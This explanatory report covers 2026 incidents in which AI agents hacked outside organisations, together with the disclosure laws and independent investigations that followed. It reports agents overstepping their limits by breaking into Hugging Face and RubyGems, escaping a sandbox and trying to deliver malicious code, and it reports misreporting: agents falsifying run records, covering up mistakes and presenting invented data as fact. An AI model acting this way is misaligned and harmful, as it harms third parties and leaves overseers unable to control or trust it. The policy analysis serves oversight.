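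Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. However, the conditions were favourable because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, some of the network's usual protections were off, and there were automated defences but no security team to respond.

Zero Energy did not test whether a model could escape a sandbox, which is a different problem from breaking into a company network. But a sandbox with no known flaws is less reassuring when a model can look for unknown ones at this price. An early version of Mythos Preview had found no unknown flaws, but the newest models might. Claude's hacking ability has also grown. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, more than twice as many as Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos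 5.2*, a commentary on the system card.

GPT-6 Astra is the more worrying of the two OpenAI models because it also tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. It did this in about a third of UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, though it usually recognised that the exercises were fake.

UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. It also monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test's limits, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The institute had taken neither precaution in July. The offline test revealed more skill than the institute had expected, which weakens the case for connecting hacking tests to the internet.

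### Another set-up error

The range still had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines, although they had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute, which described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do once inside such a network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. The error probably does not explain their success on its own, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed.

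The mistake went unnoticed through five months of work and an outside review before the runs. A similar error in Irregular's range exposed real companies, but this one only made a measurement harder to interpret, because this range was entirely offline.

UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation inside Zero Energy and to test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It could also have a model search the range for unintended shortcuts before the scored runs. Anthropic now asks its partners to do much the same with the sandbox.

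## Who finds out: disclosure, reporting law and outside investigation

Developers, testers and victims voluntarily published most of what is publicly known about the 2026 incidents. California had the only state law in force that required AI developers to report incidents, and that law probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

### California's definition of an incident

The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as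 the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

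The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one possible cause, so legislators had considered AI models hacking on their own, but they set the threshold far above anything that happened in 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so only the law's deception category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests hacking.

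The attack probably falls outside the law for a different reason. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared it with each part of the definition in July and concluded that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company knew then whether they had tried to hide anything. METR has since found that some agents falsified records of their own runs, which strengthens the argument, even if they were trying to fool an automated scorer. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and limited losses is far less serious than mass harm. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't settle such questions without the information that incident reports are supposed to produce.

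The other cases fit the definition even less. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 repeatedly lied to strangers, but the law covers only deception of the developer. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the four incidents at Irregular, and the false tip in Philadelphia hurt no one. None of the seven cases compared earlier would clearly have required a report.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. A September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee lists late amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

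Even a report that reaches the state contains little detail. The developer has to say when the incident happened, why it meets the definition and whether the company was using the model internally, but it can describe the event itself in a "short and plain statement". The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and legislature an annual summary without company names. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

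Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. This could give the state some warning before an incident. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which the research institute LawAI published alongside proposals for California, notes that companies choose which assessments to make. A company can therefore report less to the state by examining its risks less thoroughly.

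### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so New York will get faster reports but of the same few events.

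The more useful addition for testing is Illinois's requirement that large developers have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state required this when Illinois passed its law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the audits cover test environments, an auditor could find a range left online before a model attacks anyone through it.

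In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. LawAI argues that "property" seems to mean physical objects, in which case the attack on Hugging Face would not count.

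The European Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also calls for developers to report such breaches if their models contributed to them. Neither document binds courts, but the Commission enforces the rules and says it will follow its own interpretation.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it may have had to do so only because GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. On LawAI's reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the attack under the Act, and the report then had to cover the internal model as well. A break-in by unreleased models alone might not require a report, and one such model, Anthropic's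 research model, has already broken into a company's application by itself.

OpenAI did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects the unclear definition was part of the reason. A simpler explanation for RubyGems, at least until September, is that OpenAI's staff reportedly did not know their agents were responsible, and a company cannot report an incident it doesn't know about.

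### Disclosure by choice

The United States has no federal requirement to report dangerous AI incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar rule for a developer whose model did the hacking.

No law required OpenAI's announcement of July 21, but the company was unlikely to be able to keep the attack quiet. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and found evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily, since at least two of its victims had noticed nothing, but OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records and publish the results. Anthropic's warning to Irregular then led to the disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and eventually Google.

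This sequence is the best argument for disclosure, voluntary or not. One company's announcement exposed a fault that had affected four developers and gone unnoticed since January. In July, KQED cautioned that silence from Meta and Google did not mean they had no incidents, and by the end of September both had confirmed one.

Voluntary disclosure also left gaps, as the case of the hijacked German-language wiki showed. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The allegations are untested, and not every incident was necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents.

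The complaint also describes an incident on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. That response would be much slower than OpenAI's target of pausing serious cases within 30 minutes.

OpenAI has started to publish smaller failures as well. In September it released six reports on misbehaving agents, including some that had covered up mistakes or presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. No American law requires this much disclosure, but OpenAI decides which cases to include.

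### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research gave outsiders their first detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agreed to it on July 29, eight days after its announcement. The three investigators received unredacted transcripts, spoke at length with nine researchers and could request more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The original plan allowed only two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. METR says each return greatly improved their understanding and led them to revise the report. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 more, including some duplicates, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. To check that set, the investigators took 100 random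 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about events from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the investigators' data came from July 7 or later. They could not examine the earlier message boards, the attack on OpenAI's own cluster on July 19, the security failures or the planned fixes. They also could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

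The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off access to the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out resampling, which helped Anthropic overturn its first explanation of what its own models had done. METR had to rely on what the OpenAI agents wrote and did at the time. It also cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, deliberately misled the investigators.

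OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI cut nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes the cut. One noted cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, which is very important for finding causes. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

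An investigation is hard to call fully independent when the company under investigation agrees the questions, controls the evidence and can edit the result. METR took no payment, but it needs OpenAI's goodwill to be given access again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

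In METR's defence, its report contradicted OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face and described its own limits in detail. OpenAI's control affected which questions the investigators could ask, but it does not seem to have distorted the answers much.

### Eight weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's eight-week agreement gives METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also allows its employees to share confidential information with METR. The company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, though both sides must agree to any extension.

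The agreement was useful before METR published anything, because preparing for it led Anthropic to discover the January break-in that its own search had missed.

The drawback is that these investigations can be slow. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR still appears to have published nothing on the incidents. The report on OpenAI, by contrast, came out four weeks after the two sides agreed on terms. METR's proposal for such investigations, as The Decoder describes it, includes a narrow early inquiry to establish the basic facts and a full one that could take weeks or months.

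For a full inquiry, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and the interviews.

### Proposals for reporting and investigation

METR also wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely. Companies could do this without a new law, but so far METR has had to negotiate its access with each company separately.

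In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one that sets up certification for independent organisations that assess AI models and one that creates a register of AI auditors. He then ordered state agencies to recommend further changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like the one involving Hugging Face. The governor's office announced the results on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

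The recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and release. CalMatters reports that they would also widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that an auditor would not depend on the company for its next job. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, which could help someone who sees a problem while working for an outside tester. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. METR could not promise anyone unredacted findings after its work at OpenAI.

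The state would also gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and would have to investigate after each shutdown order. This rule would not have led to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI learned that its agents were involved at least a week after the attack. LawAI wants a broader power to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish findings, even without a shutdown order. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

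LawAI would also replace most of California's definition with events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report a model that gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no harm results. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model behind the July attack used enough computing power to count under the current law. The state could also send confidential warnings to other developers. If one developer had found and reported the fault at Irregular in January, such a warning might have protected the other three.

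This definition would cover nearly all of the summer's hacking cases, but it could also produce a great many reports. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes, so a million similar episodes would contain about 100 reportable events. Most would be minor, and the state would have to pick out the serious ones. Regular summaries would suit such cases better than individual reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, with urgent reports only for the most severe events.

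Shared standards for dangerous tests have progressed less. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other technology companies had announced a voluntary safety alliance after the Hugging Face attack. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that such initiatives cannot replace government rules. The testing failures support Branch's argument, because Irregular and its customers needed no new standard to know that they should check that a range was offline.

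None of the November recommendations is binding. California's legislators return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it once fought. Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills within days of OpenAI's July announcement, one of which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Neither appears to have become law.

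### Would penalties keep developers quiet?

The main objection to tougher rules is that companies may stop looking for incidents or talking about them. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure.

California's current law already has a mild form of this problem. Its 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a company that doesn't read its transcripts. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and has had to explain a series of embarrassing cases as a result, which it would not have had to do if it hadn't searched.

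The lawsuit against OpenAI may lead other developers to conclude that it is safer not to count incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing state investigations. But the figure of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told investigators, and Bonta used it against the company in a public statement. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had cooperated constructively and complained that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

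The fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone. Bonta is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, not SB 53, and wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, about what METR's investigation cost in computing. A court order restricting OpenAI's testing would matter much more, as would criminal liability. LawAI sees an arguable case under the main federal hacking law, though courts would have to decide whether a company can intend a break-in that its agents carried out unasked. LawAI wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly let their agents break in. That change would make every disclosure riskier for the company making it.

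Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

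A sensible law would punish a developer more for hiding an incident, or for failing to look for one, than for finding one. But reporting an incident should not protect a developer completely. A company that ignores repeated warnings, as OpenAI did before July, should still be held responsible if it reports the incident afterwards, and the organisations its agents broke into may still want compensation.
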